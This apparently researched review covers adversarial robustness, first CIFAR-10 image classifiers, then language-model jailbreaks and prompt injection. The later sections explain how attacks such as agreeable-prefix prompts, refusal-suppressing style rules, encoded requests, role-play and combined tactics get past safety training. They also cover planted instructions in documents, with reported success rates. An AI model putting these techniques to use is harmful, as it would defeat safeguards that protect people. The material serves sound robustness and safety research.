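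The ceiling depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a power law, which has no floor on the loss, to the lowest loss at each level of computation. At $10^{25}$ operations and with images of current quality, it predicts a loss of 0.50, or about 88% robust accuracy. The formula above predicts 0.61, or about 80%, and a third, more complicated one predicts slightly less. All three fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs alone cannot establish that progress will stop near 90%.

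In an earlier study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found even smaller returns to computation. They adversarially trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, loss, number of attack steps and training length. Among the best models at each level of computation, robust accuracy grew in proportion to the number of operations raised to the power 0.01. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. For the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the loss formula predicts a gain of about 2.4 points from the same increase in computation.

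The difference may come from how the two groups used their computation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained with either no generated images or one million, so most of their extra computation went into larger networks and longer training on much the same data. Their runs with generated images improved faster with added computation than their runs without.

Their exponent is too imprecise for long extrapolations. If it is exactly 0.01, going from 60% to 90% would take about $4\times10^{17}$ times as much computation, but if it is 0.015, it would take less than a trillion times as much. Their best model reached 60.14%, and they got only 59.92% when they repeated a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Bhavya Kailkhura is an author of both.

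### Millions of images from 50,000 photographs

The number of generated images can be misleading as a measure of data. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out that the leading recipe uses no additional real images to train its generator. All the artificial dogs and ships therefore derive from CIFAR-10's original photographs. They collected these results for the recipe, measured with AutoAttack at 8/255:

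| Generated images | Parameters in the network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 46 million | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 36 million | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 36 million | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 267 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The three runs with generated images also lasted at least four times as long as the run without them, and the last used a much larger network, so the images alone do not explain the differences. Wu, Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, training the same vision transformer for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its robust accuracy against a 40-step attack was 56.9% with CIFAR-10 photographs alone and 73.8% with 90% generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. The contrast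 was probably larger because training on photographs alone meant about 1,000 passes over the same pictures, and Wu and colleagues did not stop early to limit overfitting.

A larger transformer, trained for longer on the same 50 million generated images plus the originals, reached 74.97% under AutoAttack. The generator itself learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so the whole procedure used only the information in those photographs. The lower bounds of Schmidt and colleagues apply to every learning algorithm, including this one, so the number of photographs needed for about 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is at most 50,000. The dataset therefore already contained enough information to do much better than the 47% that prompted the data-scarcity account in 2018, but adversarial training was overfitting to it.

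The reason generated images help so much is less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues found better results with lower FID, which indicates higher image quality, but Huang and colleagues suspect that quality may not be the most important factor. They cite evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and found that networks trained on them concentrate the information for classification in fewer directions. An easier dataset could lead a network to learn simple patterns that also work on new images, even if the generated images are no more realistic.

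### Gains from the same images

On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, the record accuracy under attack for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.28% in July 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models for this test, none more recent than 2024. The model with the record has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, 5.9 points below that of the best standard model.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) set that record without new data, by modifying the finished 73.71% network while leaving its parameters unchanged. When a value inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the method replaces it with that average. Small variations around the average contribute little to ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them. The replacement also blocks the gradient at those values, so part of the 1.57-point gain could come from making the attack's search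 harder. This is less likely to explain the whole gain, because AutoAttack includes an attack that needs no gradients.

Training longer on the same images can also help. Wu and colleagues' first transformer reached 71.31%, and tripling the length of training raised this to 72.52%. The 74.97% result came from a transformer about three times as large, with five times as much training. That last run processed about 500 million images, by the usual count of 50,000 per epoch. This is as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best run processed, but with a sixth as many distinct images.

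Huang and colleagues also rewarded the classifier during adversarial training for matching the generator's internal representation of each image. This raised robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7% with the original photographs alone, but only from 71.3% to 72.0% with 50 million generated images.

### Attacked images that people also misread

The argument for a ceiling near 90% would be stronger if people made similar errors. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network. Three members of their team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

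On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44%. Assuming the people would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four people labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like another animal or object, and most people chose the same wrong class as the network. In the others, people could not clearly see any object.

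Adversarial training assumes that an attack doesn't change an image's correct label. That assumption fails for these images, and a classifier that gave the original label would disagree with what people see. Attacks used during training can cause the same problem. In one example, a ten-step attack made an image of a horse look like something between a horse and a dog, while the training label remained "horse".

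The human estimate is rough, partly because it comes from only three participants. They were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals, which implies that they also misread 300 to 400 of the originals. Roughly a third of their errors may therefore be due to small, unclear photographs rather than the attack. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might succeed more often. The close match between the human figure and the formula's ceiling could be partly coincidence.

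Whether an attack produces invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on standard ones. A standard network fails on changes that people barely notice, so invalid images explain little of CLIP's 0% accuracy at 4/255. They become a bigger problem as networks become more robust, because an attacker then has to alter the features that people also use.

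Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The remaining 17-point gap comes from images that people can still recognise but the network cannot.

### When more data lowers clean accuracy

Two papers prove that more data can make adversarially trained models perform worse on unaltered inputs. Neither result shows that robustness suffers, although the papers' titles can give that impression.

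Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, compare the clean loss of a standard model with that of an adversarially trained one. Each example contains measurements that average $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with noise of standard deviation σ. The attacker can shift each measurement by ε. For a single measurement, adversarial training chooses the weight $w$, within fixed limits, that maximises

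$$w\bar{x} - \varepsilon|w|,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the training measurements after each is multiplied by its label. If $\bar{x}$ lies between −ε and ε, the best weight is zero, because the attacker could more than cancel anything the measurement contributes.

Suppose ε is larger than μ. In a small sample, noise can push $\bar{x}$ above ε, and the model then uses the measurement. As examples accumulate, $\bar{x}$ settles near μ and the model stops using it, which lowers its clean performance. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap in clean loss grows with every additional example if ε exceeds every μ. Under attack, however, the model does better without the measurement because the attacker controls it, so the expected robust loss falls as examples accumulate.

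If ε is smaller than every μ, the gap eventually shrinks, but it can grow for a long time first. When all measurements have the same μ and σ, it grows at least until the number of examples reaches

$$2\log\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\right)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2,$$

provided ε is more than about half of μ. With ε at 90% of μ and noise 100 times as large as μ, that is about 46,000 examples, close to the size of CIFAR-10.

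*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the robust model's own clean loss on the same kind of data. With a weak attacker, every additional example lowers the loss. When ε is only slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again, and the rising stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. When ε is at least as large as every μ, the loss rises with every example added beyond some sample size. Most of these proofs use a linear loss, but the paper also gives a two-dimensional example in which more data always increases the clean error rate if the attacker is strong enough.

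CIFAR-10 at 8/255 mostly resembles the weak-attacker case, since clean and robust accuracy both rose as researchers added generated images. Faint patterns that the attacker can reverse presumably behave like measurements with μ below ε. Learning to ignore them may explain part of the remaining gap in clean accuracy.

### How much each limit matters

The loss formula gives an estimate of what would happen to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues if each limit disappeared.

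| Change | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7% |
| Perfect image quality | 78.0% |
| Unlimited network size | 78.1% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 79.3% |
| Unlimited network size and images of the same quality | 83.7% |
| Unlimited perfect images | 85.4% |
| Unlimited network size and perfect images | 89.8% |

Data matters most in these estimates, but unlimited images of current quality would add less than six points. Unlimited perfect images, the closest equivalent to endless real photographs, would add about twelve. The adversarial-data claim therefore holds for CIFAR-10 only in a limited form. Adversarial training, unlike standard training, turns additional images into robustness, but even with unlimited perfect images, a network of fixed size would fail on about one attacked image in seven. Some of those failures would be on images that no longer match their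 labels, and the human study suggests that redefining the attack would remove many of them.

It is not yet known whether the same proportions hold for larger images and more classes, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for similar measurements on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues ran a small version of that test by adversarially training two networks on ImageNet at 4/255. Both networks had standard pretraining from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. Their robust accuracy was 49.4% and 51.6%, and adding 4 million generated images raised it to 54.3% and 54.9%. ΔCLIP reached 60.0% after adversarial training on over a billion image-text pairs from the web, though without training on ImageNet's categories. More data still helps at this scale, but the results are too few and too different in method to show where the gains would end.

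## Do language models become harder to fool as they grow?

Larger language models are harder to fool on some tasks, but on others they are no harder to fool, or even easier, unless developers train them on attacked examples. Most experiments vary the size of the model rather than the amount of training text, so they are better evidence about the effect of size than the effect of data.

### How attacks on text differ from attacks on pixels

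An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly but can only replace a token with a different token. The gradient gives some indication of which replacements might raise the model's loss, but it describes the effect of tiny changes, and every token replacement is a large one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that automated search over text is therefore extremely inefficient, and that people still find stronger jailbreaks than programs do. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier.

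Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much protection discrete tokens give. A language model turns each token into a vector of numbers, called activations, which can change as smoothly as pixel values. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to swap about eight tokens to control one output token, but could do the same by directly altering only about a twenty-fourth of one token's activations. Activations hold far more information than a token does, and the two attacks were about equally strong per bit of input the attacker controlled, so discrete tokens protect a model mainly by limiting how much information the attacker can change.

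Across models from 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the attacker had to control between 16 and 25 bits of activations for each bit of output, and model size made little difference to this ratio.

There is also no agreed definition of a "small" change to text. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks designed to keep the text looking the same, usually measured by the number of edits, from attacks designed to preserve its meaning. A change can be large by one standard and small by the other. For example, rewording every sentence of a film review changes most of the letters but may not change the verdict. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) adds that it is hard to change text without people noticing.

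An attacker can avoid the problem by adding to the original text instead of changing it. A spam email with ten meaningless words at the end is still spam. The perturbation budget is then the number of added tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, ten tokens can form about $10^{47}$ endings. At Fort's rate of eight input tokens for each output token, ten should be more than enough to reverse a yes-or-no answer.

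### Larger models trained on the same text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5's developers report a training set of 18 trillion tokens.

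For the main tests, Howe and colleagues turned each model into a classifier and fine-tuned it in the standard way on 20,000 examples of one task. They then attacked it by adding text to the input, using GCG, which relies on the model's gradients; BEAST, which does not; and a baseline that tries random tokens. On two tasks, the added text could not change the correct answer because the instructions told the model to ignore it. On the others, the researchers checked this on a sample by hand.

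The table gives three of the results for Pythia.

| Task | Clean accuracy, smallest model | Clean accuracy, largest model | Success rate of GCG as models grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% | Falls from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Is an email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% | Higher at 6.7 billion parameters than at 124 million |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% | No clear improvement |

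On the word-length task, the largest model was eight points more accurate than the smallest but no more robust, so learning a task better evidently does not guarantee robustness on it. Results were also mixed for Qwen2.5, whose larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two chatbot replies was less harmful, but not on spam.

The figure of under 20% on film reviews also depends on a short attack. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for ten steps on reviews and spam and for two on word length, so that success rates would not all end up near 0% or 100%. Longer attacks did better. If ρ is the success rate and $C$ the attacker's computation, their results roughly follow

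$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,C^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If $a$ were 1, an attack that succeeds 20% of the time would succeed half the time with four times the computation. For larger models $a$ was usually smaller, so extra computation helped the attacker less, but on word length size hardly mattered here either.

Chance also has a large effect on robustness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the project, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned copies of Pythia models saved at different points in the last 3% of pretraining. These copies had seen almost the same text, but their robustness varied widely. Differences between saved copies and between random starting points could affect robustness more than a twofold change in model size, and sometimes more than a tenfold one. Howe and colleagues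 suggest that training can lead to many solutions that fit ordinary data equally well, only some of which are robust. Pythia's developers pretrained each size only once, so some of the variation in robustness between sizes may be due to chance.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares 21 pretrained models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds that those with more capacity generally tolerate larger perturbations. But models with less than 70% clean accuracy had almost no robustness, so part of the trend reflects whether a model could do the task at all. Among the capable models the trend was uneven, and one with 3 billion parameters was slightly more robust than one with 7 billion.

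Larger models at least take more computation to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the computation needed to jailbreak Qwen2.5 chatbots on half of a set of harmful requests. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised it 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for a low-compute attack that uses ready-made templates. Much of the 20-fold increase comes from running a network 14 times as large at every step. After ten attempts, the templates still succeeded on 94% of requests against the largest model, compared with 99% against the smallest.

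### What attacked examples add

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples with GCG and added the altered examples, with their correct labels, to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from this pool and some unaltered.

After five rounds, which used only 1,000 newly attacked examples, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed about the same or improved. By comparison, the largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the added size brought no gain on the word length task.

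Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. However, they needed more computation in total, because each round requires more for a larger network. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

Attackers gained faster than defenders at every size tested. Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against a model that has had a given amount of adversarial training. The relation is roughly

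$$\text{attack computation} \;\propto\; (\text{training computation})^{s}, \qquad s<1.$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, using a hundred times as much compute for adversarial training would make an attack require only ten times as much. This relationship doesn't show which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for every input. For a given amount of adversarial training, larger models also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues, though they have not tested models large enough to find out.

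The robustness depended partly on where the added text appeared. Models trained against GCG text at the end of the input also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds its text in the same place. When the researchers instead inserted the GCG text nine-tenths of the way through a spam-task email, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept much less. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning. Image models trained against one kind of perturbation have a similar weakness, but someone attacking text has many more places and forms to choose from.

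Adversarial training can also start during pretraining. *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models, and both improved on three sets of deliberately difficult questions. BERT's score rose by 5.0 to 6.4 points on one set, which adds misleading sentences to the passage a model must read. The test questions were fixed, so the gains do not measure how well the models would resist an attacker who searches for their particular weaknesses.

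### Size is not the same as data

Howe and colleagues cannot say whether more pretraining text makes a model more robust, because every Pythia model was trained on the same text, which gave the largest model roughly a thousandth as much text per parameter as the smallest. Qwen2.5 was trained on up to 60 times as much text as Pythia, but the two families also differ in design and in the kind of text, since much of Qwen2.5's was computer-generated. Howe and colleagues also estimate, based on the previous generation of Qwen models, that only the smallest Qwen2.5 model was trained on all 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on about 10.5 trillion.

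Each classifier was also fine-tuned on only 20,000 labelled examples, fewer than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A proponent of the data-scarcity account could reply that the models were pretrained on a great deal of text but fine-tuned on few examples of spam or film reviews.

Reward models, which score chatbot replies, offer a test with far more task data. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three of them, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Their developers had trained them on 26 million pairs of better and worse replies, 1,300 times as many examples as Howe and colleagues used, apparently without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often as model size increased. A shortage of task examples is therefore unlikely to be the only reason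 that larger models aren't reliably more robust. It is unclear from this comparison how the same models would have done with fewer pairs.

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025), which studies models that find relevant passages for a search query, comes closer to separating the effect of data from that of training method. The models' robustness to attack followed no clear formula under standard training. Adversarial training made them more robust at every model size and every amount of data, and their robustness then improved smoothly as either increased. Carmon and colleagues found a similar pattern with extra images on CIFAR-10.

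### Thinking for longer before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra computation makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to fool. They note that larger pretraining runs have done little to improve robustness, and cite a comparison in which models pretrained with more computation were less robust to jailbreaks.

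In one test, the model had to solve a sum and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one. Longer reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. With enough reasoning, however, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero. The same happened in most tests with web pages that contained hidden instructions. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks.

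The benefit of longer reasoning depended on having a clear rule. Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence that it helped when an attacker could freely reword harmful requests. They attribute this to rewording that makes the requests sound innocent, so that answering them may not break any rule.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar split in 12 open models when they varied the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of the instructions planted in a document when its reasoning was shortest and about 75% when it was longest. The prompts told it to follow no instructions in the document, and Wu and colleagues think longer reasoning helped it apply that rule. Longer reasoning made almost no difference to how the models handled openly harmful requests.

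Reasoning may help more when the harm is hard to spot. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when a model combines several pieces of a long text. One of OpenAI's open models responded safely 27.0% of the time with low reasoning effort, 64.6% with medium and 80.4% with high.

Longer reasoning can also create new weaknesses. Wu and colleagues counted a planted instruction as successful if it influenced the reasoning itself, and by this measure one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If each token has a probability $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is $1-(1-p)^L$, which rises with $L$. These weaknesses matter most when attackers can read the reasoning, for example to find a secret, or when the model can take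 actions while it reasons.

Reasoning does not remove the problem in newer models either. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) attacked nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most held to their answers better than models without such reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that reason in hidden vectors were generally easier to fool than models that write out their steps. It suggests that written steps give a model more chances to override an early misleading signal.

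### Why reasoning helps some models more than others

Extra reasoning helped much less against altered pictures. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of adversarial pictures at first, and still misclassified 39% with the most reasoning tested. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that a model must already be robust enough to make sense of an attacked input before it can reason about it usefully.

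McDonald and colleagues tested this on three chatbots from the LLaVA family. An attacker altered a picture to make the chatbot misname an object's shape, colour or texture. As a simple way to add computation, the researchers put a sentence with the correct description in the prompt, told the chatbot to trust it over the picture, and repeated the sentence up to five times. They counted the steps the attack needed, up to a limit of 100. In a separate test, the chatbots classified 200 pictures, either directly or after reasoning in writing. Other researchers had altered these pictures to fool different models.

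| Chatbot | Attack steps at 16/255, without and with five repeats | Attack steps at 64/255, without and with five repeats | Accuracy on altered pictures, direct and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with standard CLIP | 5.7 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 7.4 | 38.0% / 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 18.8 / 27.2 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 56.0% / 65.5% |
| Δ²LLaVA | attack failed | 25.4 / 63.2 | 62.0% / 73.0% |

At the 64/255 budget, repeating the description helped Δ²LLaVA, which had the most adversarial training, far more than the other models. LLaVA with FARE benefited clearly only at the smaller budget, which is closer to the 2/255 used in its training. The evidence from the 200 altered pictures is weaker because the differences between models are small enough to be chance. Reasoning corrected a net 13 answers for standard LLaVA, 19 for LLaVA with FARE and 22 for Δ²LLaVA. But standard LLaVA gained 25 answers on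 the unaltered versions, so the attack removed about half of the benefit.

Greater size did not make up for the lack of adversarial training here. McDonald and colleagues gave two much larger models a harder version of the test, with 1,000 possible answers instead of 30. Reasoning raised accuracy on the altered pictures from 27.0% to 27.5% for a 90-billion-parameter Llama model and from 13.0% to 18.0% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

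One direct comparison tested a single reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, with and without brief adversarial fine-tuning of its image network. Thousands of tokens of reasoning made the model significantly more robust only after that fine-tuning. This may be because the language model reasons about whatever the image network passes on. If an attack has already made the image network represent a picture as something else, further reasoning starts from the wrong description.

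It is harder to tell whether the gains on text also depend on earlier exposure to attacks. Zaremba and colleagues did not train o1 against the attacks they tested, but OpenAI had already given it safety training. The researchers did not compare o1 with a reasoning model that had no safety training.

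## Do jailbreaks of safety-trained models show too little data or the wrong data?

The evidence suggests that the problem is mainly the wrong data rather than too little. Training a model to refuse more plainly worded harmful requests does little to stop jailbreaks, but training it to refuse disguised requests stops most jailbreaks that use the same kind of disguise. More examples help when they cover new ways of asking. Some jailbreaks also exploit a conflict between the aims of training, which extra examples alone may not remove.

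### Why a jailbreak is different evidence

An attack that makes CLIP label a dog as a cat causes a recognition error, but a jailbreak usually works only if the model understands the request and answers it competently. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that most adversarial examples cause errors, while a jailbreak brings out an ability that the developer wanted to restrict. The same jailbreak can also work on many different requests, and people can usually read it.

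Models learn to refuse mainly from a set of safety examples far smaller than the pretraining corpus, so a model pretrained on a huge corpus may still have had little data for learning to refuse. More pretraining could even make jailbreaks easier by adding abilities that the safety examples don't cover.

The claims about data scarcity apply more naturally to the safety-training data. Its ordinary examples are plainly worded harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and its adversarial examples are similar requests worded to get past a refusal. If enough ordinary data makes a model robust, a model trained on enough plain examples should also learn to refuse disguised requests.

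### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict.

One such attack tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then unlikely to follow. GPT-4 answered seven of 32 harmful requests with this attack, two when the opening phrase was a neutral greeting, and one without any attack. Another attack sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal. GPT-4 answered eight requests with these rules and none when Wei and colleagues reversed them.

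They trace the conflict to the training objective. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL measures how much their answers differ. If there is one way to comply and one way to refuse, the best π satisfies

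$$\frac{\pi(\text{comply})}{\pi(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{comply})}{\pi_0(\text{refuse})}\; e^{-\Delta/\beta},$$

where Δ is the extra reward for refusing. Suppose a certain wording makes the earlier model's odds of complying 1,000 times as high. It does the same to the trained model, unless Δ is also larger for that wording by about 6.9β. More examples do not change this formula. A developer would have to reward refusals more strongly or choose a smaller β, and a smaller β allows larger changes in the model's other behaviour.

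*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* supports the idea that the training objective matters. It replaces a standard loss with one that teaches the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, and adds a second loss that removes harmful knowledge. The paper reports much better resistance to a wide range of jailbreaks. But the partial harmful answers are also a new kind of training data, so the improvement may not come from the objective alone.

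Wei and colleagues call their other explanation "mismatched generalization", which means that safety training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Large models learn to read various codes and unusual formats during pretraining, but safety examples probably include few harmful requests written that way. When they encoded the 32 harmful requests and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 answered 11. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only one, mostly because it couldn't read the code. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack but less vulnerable to a popular role-play prompt, which worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

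This second explanation describes a form of data scarcity, because the model lacks examples of refusal for some kinds of input it can handle. But more examples of the kinds already covered would not help much. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, shows how narrow the benefit of targeted training can be. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and three of four popular role-play prompts failed on every request. It also refused a harmless request in the same style. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

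The strongest attacks combined several simple ones. The best combination worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4, and another worked on 84% of the requests to Claude. Wei and colleagues then tried three attacks on 317 new requests, and at least one attack worked on 96% of them with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also finds that combining techniques can defeat a model that resists each of them separately.

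Wei and colleagues conclude that more data and larger models cannot fix these problems. That conclusion is too strong if "more data" includes examples chosen to fill the gaps. Their evidence is also indirect, as they acknowledge, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data. Training the same model on different safety examples would be a better test.

### Plain and disguised requests in training

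*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) examines jailbreaks from two collections of real conversations with chatbots. In 16,854 prompts, the researchers found 5,688 distinct tactics, such as presenting a harmful request as a joke or adding a content warning. The average prompt used about six. They also sampled 500 prompts from each of three public safety datasets and found only 66 to 84 distinct tactics per sample, with about two per prompt. The difference is partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only real prompts that could get past a lightly trained model.

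No dataset could include every combination of the 5,688 tactics, since there are about 16 million ways to choose two and about 31 billion ways to choose three. Safety training can succeed only if what a model learns from some combinations also applies to others.

The researchers built a dataset called WildJailbreak to test this. It contains 262,000 prompts with answers, almost all written by language models, and has four kinds of example:

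- harmful requests in plain wording, with refusals
- harmless requests in plain wording that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers
- harmful requests disguised with two to seven tactics, with refusals
- harmless requests in the same elaborate style, with helpful answers

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples, filtered to exclude refusals, and 50,000 examples of each kind in WildJailbreak. They then trained other versions that left out some of those kinds.

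| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

When trained only on plain examples, the model learned to refuse plain requests but still answered more than half of the disguised ones. With only disguised examples, it refused nearly all disguised requests but answered about a fifth of the plain ones. Each version left out two of the four kinds of examples, so both presumably had the same number of safety examples. If so, the difference between them must come from what the examples contained. This is strong evidence against the ordinary-data claim about refusals, at least for a model of this size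 trained on 50,000 plain harmful requests.

A model trained only on harmful examples refused more than half of the harmless requests in elaborate wording. The effect was largely confined to that style, since the model refused 10.0% of plain harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, compared with 8.8% when trained on all four kinds of examples. A likely reason is that every elaborate prompt in the harmful-only set came with a refusal, so the model could predict the right response from the style alone.

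The harmless examples may also have improved resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks. The researchers tested the models on a well-known family of role-play prompts from another source. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests answered 44.3% of these prompts, and the one trained only on plain examples answered 43.7%. Adding disguised harmless requests to the disguised harmful ones reduced the rate to 16.0%, even though none of the added examples showed a refusal. With all four kinds of examples, the rate was 14.0%. Perhaps the model could no longer rely on style and had to learn more about what makes the request itself harmful.

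These results on outside prompts are a better guide to new attacks than the 1.7% in the table, which was measured on disguised requests that the researchers made in the same way as the training examples. The researchers wrote all the training prompts in advance, without searching for ones that defeated the model as it learned. The experiment shows the value of adversarial examples, but it lacks the inner maximum of adversarial training.

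The number of examples mattered too, even when they were the right kinds. In a separate series of runs with 150,000 general examples, adding 2,000 safety examples made the model much safer. It took up to 60,000 safety examples to get more than 95% of responses right, counting both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

### Generating prompts that attackers might write

Adversarial training for chatbots searches for prompts or perturbations that defeat the current model, but it often starts from a small, fixed list of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this list is now the main weakness. The formula of Mądry and colleagues averages the worst-case loss over a distribution of inputs, so a developer can fail to find the worst change to each prompt, or can average over too few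 of the prompts that people might write. According to Hu and colleagues, researchers have worked mainly on the first problem. A model may therefore resist an optimised string of tokens but comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense.

The paper that introduces Distributional Adversarial Training attributes the gap in training prompts to the variety of human language and to the large number of examples that robust learning can require, citing Schmidt and colleagues on the second point. Its method generates more of the missing prompts.

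Hu and colleagues start from a harmful answer and work backwards to prompts that could produce it. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is poorly suited to this task. A diffusion language model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so they fix the beginning of a harmful answer and have such a model fill in the prompt before it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 prompts, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that draw out the most harmful answers, which gives 1,600 prompts in total.

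They then train the model adversarially on these prompts. For a prompt $x$, a harmful answer $y$ and a refusal $r$, the loss is

$$\max_\delta \Big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

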